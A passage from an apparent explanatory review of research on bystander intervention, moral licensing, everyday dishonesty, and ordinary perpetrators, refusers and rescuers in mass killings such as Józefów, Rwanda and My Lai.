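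A more important qualification is that the bystanders included friends of the people fighting. *Bystanders form a resource for public safety* (Lindegaard, 2025), an overview of this research by one of the team, reports that people who know the victim or the aggressor are up to twenty times as likely as strangers to act. Someone attacked while out alone should therefore expect less than a 90% chance of help.

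Lindegaard also reports that bystanders intervene much less often in commercial robberies than in street fights. A robber usually leaves once he has what he wants, and may be carrying a weapon. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the researchers report that bystanders to the street fights were 19 times as likely to intervene once somebody became aggressive, and that the severity of the aggression made no further difference. That may not be true when the bystander's own life is in danger, as in a robbery.

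Bystanders step in more often when a crowd is punishing somebody, such as a suspected thief. But some of these bystanders held the victim down or directed others to join in. Lindegaard describes this as regulating the punishment. They were also taking part in an assault, so a high rate of involvement is not always evidence of decency.

Interventions can also fail. In Minneapolis in 2020, onlookers pleaded with the police officer kneeling on George Floyd, but Floyd died. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a 2025 study of the onlookers' actions, points out that researchers know little about why some interventions succeed. Lindegaard's overview suggests that physically separating people calms a fight better than distracting them. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, concludes that camera evidence "demonstrates conclusively" that getting people to intervene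 is not the main problem in serious emergencies, but this conclusion is too strong given the robberies.

### The risk of stepping in

Intervening in a fight seems to be less dangerous than people might expect, though fear of injury is a reasonable reason to stay out. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*, followed individual bystanders in 93 of the 219 clips. Of the 337 who only tried to calm things down, 12 (3.6%) were physically attacked. Six of them were hit once and five were shoved several times. Nobody used a weapon on them. Of the 602 bystanders who stayed out of it, one was harmed.

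The risk was about 5% for interveners who knew somebody in the conflict and 2% for strangers. The sample includes many quarrels that never became violent, which lowers the average. *The Helpful Bystander*, by Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, reports that an earlier study of assaults reported to the Copenhagen police put the risk for peacemakers at just over one in ten. Both studies measured the risk to people who chose to step in. If they chose partly because they judged it safe, the risk would be higher for someone who intervened in every fight.

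### One witness or four

The experiments and the footage seem to conflict only because the experiments measure how likely a particular person is to help, while the camera studies measure how likely it is that anyone does. Philpot and colleagues did not compare lone bystanders with bystanders in groups, so their results can't refute the bystander effect.

A victim can be slightly more likely to get help from a group than from a lone witness, even if each person in the group is less likely to help. Suppose a lone witness helps 80% of the time, and each of four witnesses helps only 40% of the time. If the four decide independently, the chance that none of them helps is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the victim gets help about 87% of the time.

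Darley and Latané gave the formula 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ for the chance that at least one witness helps, where P is the chance that any one person helps and n is the number of witnesses. With their own results, the formula gives an 85% chance of help by the end of the fit with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. But the chance of help within the first 45 seconds was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

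The formula works only if the witnesses decide independently rather than taking their cue from one another. In the extreme case, where the other three copy the first, somebody helps only 40% of the time.

Independence can also fail when witnesses never see each other, because they are all looking at the same confusing event. Suppose half of all emergencies are obvious, and each of the four witnesses helps in 70% of those. The other half are ambiguous, and each witness helps in only 10% of those. Each witness still helps 40% of the time on average, but somebody helps in 99% of the obvious cases and only 34% of the ambiguous ones. That averages 67%, so the victim would have been better off with the lone witness.

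Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalysed more than 50 comparisons from an earlier review to find out how often somebody helped:

| Number of witnesses | Separated, knowing of one another | Real groups, able to see or talk to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 87% | 51% |
| 3 | 91% | 49% |
| 4 | 84% | no studies |
| 5 | 93% | 58% |

The first column is weaker evidence for safety in numbers than it looks, because each study in it had only one real witness at a time and the group figures were calculated with the independence formula. The second column comes from watching real groups, where having more witnesses didn't make the victim more likely to get help. Better evidence for safety in numbers comes from two studies of requests for help sent online to real groups. The more people received a request, the more likely it was that somebody would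 answer, although each recipient was less likely to.

In the street footage, victims were more likely to get help when more bystanders were present, although Stalder's second column suggests that numbers should make little difference when bystanders can see each other. This is probably because a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than most events that psychologists can stage. Even so, the bystanders don't seem to act independently. On average, about 23% of those present intervened. If each of 16 people had independently had a 23% chance of intervening, somebody would have stepped in about 98% of the time, rather than the observed 91%. Some of the shortfall may come from quarrels so mild that nobody needed to act. The European Union is funding a project that combines footage with virtual reality to find out what makes groups act, according to CORDIS, its research database.

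Three or four people are often enough to stop a fight, so the 77% of bystanders who didn't intervene were not all failing in their duty. Staying back is harder to excuse when nobody else has stepped in. A kind guard in the Stanford prison experiment who looked to others for a sign that he should object would have seen another guard doing nothing.

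## Moral licensing and small-scale cheating

People may pad an expense claim or keep extra change without anyone ordering them to. Psychologists studying this everyday wrongdoing have asked whether doing a good deed makes people more willing to do a bad one afterwards, an effect called *moral licensing*, and how often people lie for money when nobody can catch them. If moral licensing is strong, past good behaviour is a poor guarantee of future good behaviour.

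### Hiring decisions at Princeton

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) started this research with three experiments on Princeton students. In the first, an experimenter stopped 119 students on campus and asked them to mark five statements about women right or wrong. Half saw claims about "most" women, such as that most women are not really smart. The rest saw the same claims about "some" women, which are harder to reject. Another 81 students saw no statements.

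Everyone then imagined running a small cement company that needed somebody to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited men or women better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant neither. Men who had been able to reject the "most women" claims favoured a man more strongly, averaging 5.1, compared with 4.4 for the "some women" group and 4.6 for those who saw no statements. Another 39 men read the statements and judged only how ambiguous they were. Their job ratings showed no such shift, so reading sexist claims did not produce it on its own.

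Women's answers did not change. Monin and Miller suspected that the statements had insulted the women, so they used a different task in the second experiment. They asked 132 students to pick one of five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant was clearly the best, and the researchers varied whether that person was a white woman, a Black man or a white man. The students then judged either the cement job or a post in a police unit whose officers told racist jokes. Those who had seen a woman or a Black man as the best applicant favoured a man or a white person for the second job more than the other students did (4.8 compared with 4.4), and the effect appeared in both sexes.

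Choosing the best-qualified applicant takes no special virtue, yet students seemed to treat it as proof that they weren't prejudiced. Their later preference for a man or a white officer wasn't much of a moral failure, since both scenarios gave a practical reason for it and the 4.8 rating was less than one point from neutral. Monin and Miller thought the earlier choice made people more comfortable saying what they already believed, but didn't make them want to discriminate more, so the experiments are better evidence about how openly people state their views than about wrongdoing.

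### Credits and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, a 2024 review by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, describes the two main explanations of licensing. Suppose a manager hires a woman on merit and a week later passes over another woman for promotion. According to the *moral credentials* theory, the first decision changes how he sees the second. He thinks he has already shown that he isn't sexist, so he takes the second decision to be a business judgement. According to the *moral credits* theory, he may know that the second decision was unfair. Hiring the first woman raised his opinion of himself above the level he needs to feel comfortable, so he can lose some of that self-regard and still feel comfortable.

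The credentials and credits theories predict licensing under different conditions. Under the credentials theory, a good act licenses a later one only if the later act can be interpreted as innocent and concerns the same kind of conduct. Hiring a woman, for example, wouldn't make a later theft look honest. Under the credits theory, a good act can license a different kind of misconduct, so a gift to charity could license a false tax return. Credits would fail, however, when the later act is blatantly wrong and contradicts the earlier one, because the person would then look like a hypocrite.

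To test these predictions, Ferguson and colleagues pooled 217 results from 31,242 participants. They thought it too subjective to judge how ambiguous each act was, so they compared studies that measured good deeds left undone, such as smaller donations, with studies that measured bad deeds. They reasoned that people see failing to do good as more ambiguous than doing harm. If either theory is right, licensing should show up in the studies of good deeds left undone, but it appeared reliably only in the studies of bad deeds (g = 0.25). Ferguson and colleagues concluded that current theories can't readily explain the pattern. Their substitute for ambiguity is rough, though, because some bad deeds, such as favouring a man for a cement job, are also highly ambiguous.

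Good deeds sometimes lead to more good deeds. People who agree to a small request, such as helping to publicise a blood drive, become more likely to agree to a larger one, such as giving blood. The pooled effect in these studies was 0.44 toward better behaviour, which is larger than the licensing effect.

Ferguson and colleagues also pooled 132 results on what people do after behaving badly. People tended to make up for it with good deeds (g = 0.27), and there was no reliable evidence that one bad act led to others. Milgram believed that his 15-volt steps led people from one shock to the next. This effect may depend on someone being there to ask for the next step.

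### How the estimate shrank

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) gave the first pooled estimate of licensing, a d of 0.31 from 91 studies with 7,397 participants. If that is right, the average person who has just done something good behaves worse than about 62% of people who haven't. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests publication bias. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) reported a similar d, 0.32, from 106 results.

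The agreement between the two analyses was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they shared most of their studies. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) compared the two datasets and found errors. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered one experiment twice, each time with a d above 3. The correct value was about 0.5, but the original paper had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. Both datasets also listed three failed replications as slightly favouring licensing, when the results had gone slightly against it. After these and other corrections, 76 independent results remained, with an average d of 0.27.

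Kuper and Bott then corrected for publication bias using two methods. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so publication bias makes small published studies show larger effects than big ones. The first method measures how effects change with a study's precision and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave -0.05, or no licensing. The second method estimates how much a non-significant result reduces a study's chance of publication and adjusts for it. It gave 0.18, which Kuper and Bott suspect is too high because journals sometimes accept results that only nearly reach significance. When they allowed for that, the second estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. They concluded that the average effect is very small, though they couldn't say that it is zero.

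The replication project Many Labs 3 repeated Monin and Miller's first experiment with 3,134 people in 2016 and found an effect size of d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. The researchers had planned to test whether the effect appeared only in men, as it had at Princeton, and they found no sign of that difference. They added the small overall effect to their analysis after seeing the results, though people often cite the replication as a success.

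*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second Princeton experiment with 932 Americans online. In the police scenario the effect was close to zero (d between 0.02 and 0.08). In the cement scenario the effect reversed, and people who had been given the chance to hire a woman favoured men less afterwards (d between -0.50 and -0.38). Other researchers had reported that writing about one's own good qualities lowers donations to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* failed to find this in separate samples of 105 students, 150 students and 940 people online.

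Critics can always say that replicators chose weak targets. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, a set of slides from October 2024, avoided that objection by drawing studies at random from the literature and repeating them with about two and a half times as many participants. They obtained 25 findings:

| Result | Original studies | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
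| Consistency (good deeds led to more good) | 4% | 20% |
| No effect | 24% | 72% |

Two of the 25 findings (8%) replicated, though one was only marginally significant. In the one that replicated clearly, people whose income came from a platform with a social purpose declared less of it for tax. The original studies were far too small. If the true effects are as small as those in the replications, the typical original study had an 11% chance of detecting one.

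### With and without an audience

All 25 repetitions took place online, where participants usually sit alone and never meet the researcher. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, argue that this is why so many failed. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and coded each by whether anyone could see what participants did.

| Who could see the participants' choices | Licensing effect (g) | After correction for publication bias |
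|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.13 | -0.01 |
| Others were present but not watching | 0.27 | -0.01 |
| The experimenter or somebody else saw them | 0.65 | 0.51 |

In each row, the researchers compared people who had just done something good with people in similar conditions who hadn't. A good deed seems to make a later lapse more likely when others are watching, and to make little or no difference when nobody is. Being watched does not make people behave worse overall.

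The stronger effect under observation is hard to explain if licensing works through private self-image, because someone who feels entitled to a lapse should feel just as entitled when alone. If licensing works through reputation, it needs a witness. Observers judge a person less harshly once they have seen her behave well, and keeping a good name probably takes less effort than earning one. After a generous act in front of others, she can therefore be a little less generous without losing their good opinion. Rotella and colleagues also found a larger effect in person (0.30) than online (0.07), as one would expect if reputation matters. They stress that the later lapse has to be modest.

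Monin and Miller's third experiment had suggested the opposite. One experimenter gave students the hiring task, then a second, apparently unconnected experimenter, who could not know whom they had hired, gave them the police scenario. Students who had hired a Black applicant still favoured a white officer about as much as those who had one experimenter for both tasks (4.8 and 4.9, compared with 4.2 for students without credentials). Monin and Miller took this as evidence that credentials also reassure people privately. But the experiment had only 30 participants, nine of whom met two experimenters. Later results conflict. In one study that Ferguson and colleagues describe, licensing occurred only when both acts were public, and in another only when the second act was private.

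Reputation is the better-supported explanation, but the evidence for it is thinner than the total of 21,770 participants suggests, because only 11 results, with 546 participants (about 50 each), come from people who were watched. After correction, the plausible range for the effect in this group runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Small face-to-face studies are also the most likely to be published because of a chance result. Rotella and colleagues found little sign of publication bias in this group, but 11 results are too few to rule it out. The watched and unwatched people were also in different experiments, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the gap. Rotella and colleagues call for a large face-to-face experiment that randomly assigns people to be watched or not, which would give much better evidence.

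### Lying about a die

Moral licensing has at most a modest effect. To see how people behave when money is the only pressure, economists let them lie in a way that nobody can trace. In the simplest version, each participant tosses a coin in private and is paid for reporting heads. If 1,000 people do this and 600 report heads, about 500 should have tossed tails, so roughly 100 of those 500, or 20%, must have lied. In general, if a share w of the group reports the winning side, the share of losers who lied is about 2w − 1, assuming that nobody lies to earn less.

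With 1,000 people, chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 14% and 26%, and with 20 people the estimate would be almost useless. Participants feel safe because nobody can tell which of the 600 lied, but this also makes it hard to find out whether the same people lie each time.

When people report a die roll, they can choose how much to lie. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi had students in Zurich roll a die in private and paid them the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. If everyone had told the truth, each number would have been reported about 17% of the time. About 35% of the students reported a five, the best result, and 27% reported a four. Only about 6% reported a six.

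Nobody gains by falsely claiming a six, and an honest person rolls one a sixth of the time, so the 6% who reported a six imply that nearly 40% of the students were honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated from the surplus of fives that about 20% lied as much as they could. The remaining students improved their result but did not always claim the maximum. Claiming a four when a five is equally safe and pays more makes sense for somebody who cares not only about money but also about not looking, or feeling, like a liar.

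In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. Raising the reward from a few cents to 50 dollars made almost no difference. After comparing many possible explanations, the economists concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. This fits the evidence on licensing, where reputation also seems to matter, but it also allows for a private conscience.

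*The Truth About Lies*, by Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig, covers 565 experiments, including coin tosses, die rolls, puzzles that participants marked themselves, and games in which one player could mislead another. It found that the size of the reward did affect dishonesty, so the two analyses disagree on this point. It also found more lying in laboratories than in the field, and substantial publication bias in almost every measure. About as many people lied about die rolls as about puzzles, but those who lied about the die exaggerated much more. One plausible reason is that a high roll needs no skill, while claiming to have solved every puzzle invites doubt.

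### The Ten Commandments and the retracted papers

Some psychologists have explained partial cheating by proposing that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely tested the idea in 2008 by asking students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. The students then marked their own work on number puzzles and were paid for each one they claimed to have solved. Those who had recalled the books exaggerated their scores, while those who had recalled the Commandments did not.

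If this were right, a moral reminder would be a simple protection against small temptations, but a large replication found no such benefit. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes 25 repetitions of the original study that followed a preset plan. In the main analysis, with 4,674 people in 19 of the repetitions, participants who could cheat claimed 0.11 more puzzles after the moral reminder than after the neutral one, with a confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The original study had found a drop of more than one puzzle, far outside that range. The reminder almost certainly has no useful effect in this task, though people may still care about their self-image in other ways.

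Some research on dishonesty has itself relied on fabricated data. A 2012 paper by Ariely, Mazar and three colleagues reported that people cheat less if they sign an honesty pledge at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. In 2021 a post on the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the data for one of the paper's experiments, on the mileage drivers reported to a car insurer. The journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had supplied that data file, denied fabricating it. In 2023 a Harvard investigation concluded that Ariely's co-author Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct, and journals retracted three more of her papers. Gino has denied the charge.

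These cases are a good reason to distrust clever tricks for making people honest, especially those supported by only one team's data. They cast much less doubt on the basic rates of lying, which dozens of independent teams have measured with a coin or a die.

### Lost wallets

Most people who lie about a die roll take a few francs from a researcher who has invited them to report whatever they like. Taking a stranger's cash is more serious. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd tested whether people would do it. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, theatres and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked the employee at the counter to deal with it, and left. The wallets were transparent cases that held a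 key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held local money worth about $13.

On average, 40% of employees wrote to the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51% wrote when it did. The rate rose with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, some wallets held a larger sum, about $94. There the rate was 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. Both the general public and a group of economists had predicted that people would return fewer wallets when they held more money.

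Employees had a stronger reason to keep a lost wallet when it held money, but people surveyed by the researchers said that keeping it would also feel more like stealing. The owner's need mattered too, since fewer employees wrote to the owner when the wallet had no key, which is valuable only to its owner. A student who reports a die roll of three as a four can tell himself that it hardly matters, but few people can tell themselves that about keeping $94 when the owner's address is beside it.

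The totals are harder to interpret than the differences. The share of employees who wrote varied widely between countries, and many wrote to nobody even when the wallet held money. Not all of them were stealing, since some will have forgotten or waited for the owner to come back. In a later repetition in China, most employees kept the wallet safe whether or not they sent an email. Unlike the students in Zurich, the employees also had witnesses, because they were at work, often near colleagues or cameras, and had just taken the wallet from somebody who could have described them.

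## Ordinary perpetrators, refusers and rescuers in mass killings

Researchers can test people's honesty with a stranger's wallet, but they can't tempt them to do anything much worse, so evidence about the gravest wrongs has to come from history. The most informative cases are those in which low-ranking people had a real chance to refuse, because an order alone can't explain what they did.

### The policemen at Józefów

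In 1942 the German authorities in occupied Poland had few soldiers to spare for killing the country's Jews, so they relied partly on police battalions. Reserve Police Battalion 101, from Hamburg, had about 500 men. Investigators questioned 210 of them in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Browning (1991) used those records to describe the men in *One Day in Jozefow*. Their average age was 39, too old for the front line. Over 60% were working class, mostly in jobs such as dock work and truck driving, and most of the rest were salesmen and clerks. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, and most of those had joined in 1937 or later. All of them had grown up before the Nazis came to power, and Hamburg was one of the least Nazi cities in Germany.

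On 13 July 1942, about three weeks after leaving Hamburg, the battalion drove to the village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was a 53-year-old career policeman whom the men called "Papa Trapp". Close to tears, he told them to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. Then he said any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. One man did. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others came forward. By nightfall the rest of the battalion had killed about 1,500 people, mostly women, children and old people, many of them shot in the neck at point-blank range.

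Fewer than 3% of the men took up Trapp's offer, but more avoided shooting. Some asked for other work once they learned what the job involved. Some hung around the trucks trying to look busy, and one of them ignored the comrades who swore at him for shirking. Others shot one, two or three people and could not go on, and their officers usually let them stop. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the policemen refused to shoot or found a way to avoid it.

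Unlike Milgram's experimenter, Trapp offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to the task, so in principle his men could refuse more easily. But they had only a few moments to decide, at dawn, in front of their comrades and just after a captain had lost his temper with the first man to step out. Browning reports that one policeman who stayed said he had not wanted the others to think him a coward, while another said that he had been cowardly. Many claimed that they had not heard the offer or couldn't remember it. That claim was self-serving, though younger men might honestly have thought the offer didn't apply to them.

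In the following months the battalion forced Jews from the ghettos onto trains to the Treblinka death camp and sent patrols to find and shoot those who had fled to the forests. The men who had shot all day at Józefów found this work easier. Decades later they still spoke of Józefów with horror, but they described the deportations with detachment, as if standing in the police cordon did not count as taking part. The men who had refused mostly stayed out of the killing. Their officers stopped choosing them for the patrols and punished them, if at all, by assigning extra guard duty or denying promotion. A lieutenant who had asked for another assignment the night before the massacre went home to Hamburg in November and later rose in rank.

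The men in the battalion faced pressure again and again, which the obedience experiments seem never to have measured, and their behavior looks consistent. But part of this consistency came from the way the battalion worked. Officers stopped asking the refusers to take part, and killing became easier for everyone else, so a small difference on the first day could grow into a large one. Some of that first difference was luck. Several men in one company asked their captain to excuse them and he refused, while others asked the first sergeant, who gave them guard duty.

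### Conformity or belief

Browning explains the killing mainly by conformity, deference to the political norms of the time, ambition and habituation. He supports this explanation in *Ordinary Men* with Milgram's and Zimbardo's experiments. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same interrogations and concluded that the men killed because they believed Jews deserved to die. Their April 1996 speeches at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum appear in Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier (1996), *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*.

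According to Goldhagen, most Germans had long regarded Jews as a mortal danger, and the state had only to give them permission to act. If he is right, the policemen believed in their cause, which fits the theory of engaged followership. He pointed out that no German was executed, jailed or seriously punished for refusing to kill Jews, and that men in at least nine police battalions knew they could refuse. Policemen took photographs of their operations, hung them on a wall and ordered copies. One member of Battalion 101 testified that there were always enough volunteers for the firing squads, and that at Józefów some volunteers had to stay behind.

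Goldhagen's best evidence is a march in the last weeks of the war, when guards took about 580 Jewish and 600 non-Jewish women away from the camp at Helmbrechts. On the second day an aide to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over three weeks they still killed 275 of the Jewish women and none of the others. Obedience can't explain the killings, since the guards were defying an order. Contempt for Jews plainly mattered, although the guards may have learned some of it in a camp system that treated Jews as the lowest of its prisoners.

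Browning accepted that antisemitism was widespread but denied that it was enough to explain the killing. One of his witnesses, Oswald Rufeisen, was a Jew passing as a Pole who had no reason to flatter the policemen. He worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, now in Belarus. Three of the 13 Germans there never joined in killing Jews, and nobody seemed to bother them about it. At least one of the others was a sadist, but Rufeisen had the impression that the men thought killing Jews was "dirty" and preferred not to discuss it. The sample is very small (the 95% confidence interval for the share who abstained runs from about 8% to 50%), but Rufeisen's account is hard to reconcile with the police being uniformly enthusiastic.

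Battalion 101 also killed people who weren't Jewish. In January 1943 some of its men were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, where they found only old people, shot 12 to 15 of them, mostly women, burned the village down and returned to the cinema. This shows that the men did not need to hate Jews to kill defenceless people, but not that they would have killed every Pole in the district, month after month, as they did the Jews.

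Fourteen of the battalion's men were young Luxembourgers who had not grown up in Germany, which in principle created a natural experiment. If German antisemitism caused the killing, they should have behaved differently from the Germans. One German witness recalled that they were present at every action after Józefów. Two of the Luxembourgers published memoirs that listed their small acts of sabotage but never mentioned Jews. Browning infers that they killed like everybody else, since they would surely have boasted of refusing. That is plausible, but the evidence is only one witness's recollection and what two memoirs leave out.

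Browning and Goldhagen disagree partly about which testimony to believe. Goldhagen rejected any statement that favoured the speaker unless other evidence confirmed it, because killers on trial will invent scruples. Browning's counterexample is a policeman who told investigators in 1964 that he remembered only a few small deportations. Two days later he came back uninvited, saying he wanted to unburden his conscience, and described how at Józefów he had missed his fourth victim on purpose, then run into the woods and vomited. Goldhagen's rule excludes such statements, so the remaining testimony is bound to make the men look more uniform than they were. The policeman's nausea is still ambiguous, because a man may be sickened by a task he thinks justified.

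Browning is more convincing about how uniformly the policemen behaved, since the evidence fits a minority of eager killers, a minority who kept out of the killing, and many in between who went along. He has not shown that those in the middle would have gone along if they had thought of the victims as neighbours. The investigators hardly asked about antisemitism, and Browning accepts that the policemen's silence on it proves nothing. Belief also cannot be cleanly separated from the situation, because by 1942 the regime had been teaching hatred for nine years. A member of another police battalion, who said that he had "believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals and subhumans", brought with him a reason to kill that the regime had helped to create.

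### How many took part in Rwanda

In Rwanda many of the killers were the victims' neighbours. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Estimates of the number of killers ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which would have included every Hutu adult. Dividing the number of victims by a typical number per killer doesn't give a reliable count because, as Human Rights Watch pointed out, one soldier with a machine gun might kill hundreds of people, while a whole group armed with clubs might kill one.

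Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, estimated the number from the size of the attacking groups instead. He defined a perpetrator as anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, whether or not they struck a blow. In 2002 he interviewed 210 sentenced prisoners who had confessed, most of them chosen at random from lists in 15 prisons. He asked how many people had joined the attack and how many *cellules*, the smallest units of local government, they came from. The 166 who could answer both questions gave an average of 22 attackers per cellule. Straus estimated that the genocide had reached about 5,850 cellules, which gives a total of nearly 129,000 attackers.

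That figure covers one attack in each place. Because the members of a group changed from day to day, Straus raised the average to between 30 and 35 for the whole genocide. He then lowered it for areas where few Tutsi lived or where rebel forces soon took control, and added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen. He estimated 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators in total, or 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54 if almost all the perpetrators were men. The weakest step is the increase from 22 to 30 or more, which rests on his judgement from months of fieldwork and raises the total by more than a third.

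Only one of the 210 prisoners said he had attacked alone. On average they admitted to killing 0.7 people each. If all the ordinary civilians who took part killed at that rate, they would account for about a quarter of the deaths, and a much smaller number of soldiers, militiamen and zealots would account for the rest. The prisoners may have understated what they did, and Straus expected his sample to miss the worst killers, many of whom had died, fled or refused to confess.

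Straus considered prisoners' answers about their motives among the least reliable. They had little reason to lie about the size of a group as long as nobody asked for names, but strong reasons to lie about why they joined it. In *The Order of Genocide*, the book based on this research, Straus reports that prisoners most often cited pressure from other Hutu, including fear of what would happen if they refused. They also often cited fear and anger over the war with the rebels, and many said the authorities had ordered the killing. They mentioned old hatred of Tutsi neighbours much less often.

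Killers who say they acted out of fear are making an excuse, but it was a better excuse in Rwanda than in Battalion 101, because attackers in Rwanda did kill Hutu who refused to join them. The economist Rogall provides some evidence about mobilisation that doesn't rely on killers' accounts. Rogall used rainfall along the roads to estimate how easily militiamen could reach each village, and found that more civilians joined the killing where access was easier. Since the militias didn't control the rain, this pattern probably arose because their arrival led civilians to take part, and not just because people in those villages already wanted to kill.

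At least 80% of Battalion 101 shot people, and at most 17% of Hutu men joined an attack. These figures don't show that Germans were five times as ready to kill as Rwandans. Trapp's men were already in uniform and under orders, but nobody knows how many of the Rwandans who stayed out of the attacks ever had a group come to their door and demand that they join.

### The helicopter at My Lai

The policemen who refused at Józefów did not stop the massacre. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam, but an American helicopter crew of three saved some of the others. The pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw the bodies from the air and landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers hiding in a bunker. He told his crew, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn, to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers, and persuaded other pilots to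 fly the villagers out. The crew also pulled a living child from a ditch full of corpses. Thompson's furious report to his superiors helped bring about the order to stop the killing.

Thompson deserves the credit he eventually received, but he was better placed to act than the men on the ground. His crew belonged to a different unit, took no orders from the officers in the village, and could see from the air how many people were dead. Some of the soldiers on the ground also refused to shoot, and at least one told their lieutenant, William Calley, so directly. But they were among their own platoon, and they did not stop the others.

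The soldiers at My Lai had lost comrades to mines and booby traps in the weeks before. Browning's *Ordinary Men*, in an extract published by The Montreal Review, links wartime brutalization to both German massacres in the east and My Lai, but questions how much it explains at Józefów. The battalion had been in Poland for three weeks and had hardly fought anybody, so for most of its men brutalization resulted from the killing rather than causing it.

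In massacres as in the laboratory, some people refuse in nearly every setting. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 35% did. The refusal rates can't be compared closely, because shooting a child and pressing a switch are such different acts. The massacres also show that a minority can refuse without saving anyone, since Battalion 101 could spare a fifth of its men and still kill everyone it had orders to kill.

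### Rescuers, and who asked them

Samuel Oliner, a sociologist, and Pearl Oliner, an education researcher, estimated that about half of one percent of the people in Nazi-occupied Europe actively helped rescue Jews. They interviewed 406 rescuers, 126 people who had done little or nothing, and 150 survivors, according to the Kirkus review of *The Altruistic Personality* (1988). They concluded that character mattered most. In a passage in Facing History's *Understanding Rescue*, they write that rescuers looked for or created opportunities to help rather than simply happening on them, and that values learned from their parents kept them going.

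The Oliners called the quality that distinguished rescuers *extensivity*, a readiness to form committed relationships and to feel responsible for people outside one's own group. Their measure correctly classified 73.1% of the people in their analysis as rescuers or non-rescuers. But it included friendships with Jews as well as upbringing and empathy, according to *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust* (Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley, 2005). Having Jewish friends may reflect an open mind, but it also depends on where a person lives and works, and it makes that person more likely to be asked for help.

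Midlarsky and colleagues measured personality alone. In 1991 they gave questionnaires to 80 rescuers whom survivors had named and 73 bystanders, most of whom had lived on the same street as a rescuer during the war. A third group of 43 had emigrated from Europe before the war and never faced the choice of whether to rescue anyone. The interviewers didn't mention the war until the questionnaires were finished, to avoid prompting anyone. Rescuers scored far higher than bystanders on social responsibility (d of about 2) and differed nearly as clearly on empathy and moral reasoning. Seven personality scores together correctly classified 84% of the rescuers and 99% of everyone else.

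The emigrants scored much like the bystanders on most scales, and personality scores distinguished the two groups little better than chance. The bystanders therefore seem to have been ordinary people, while the rescuers were unusual.

These figures are much stronger than any from laboratory studies of helping, and there are reasons to doubt them. Participants answered the questionnaires almost fifty years after the events, and having hidden a family for two years could make a person feel more responsible and compassionate. The study also compared extremes, since the rescuers had risked their lives for nothing in return and the bystanders were known to have given no help. Most people in occupied Europe probably fell somewhere in between.

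Even taken at face value, the scores would be poor at finding rescuers in advance. In a population of 100,000 with 500 rescuers, they would pick out about 420 of the rescuers. They would also wrongly pick out about one in every 112 of the 99,500 non-rescuers, or about 890 people, so about two thirds of those chosen would have rescued nobody.

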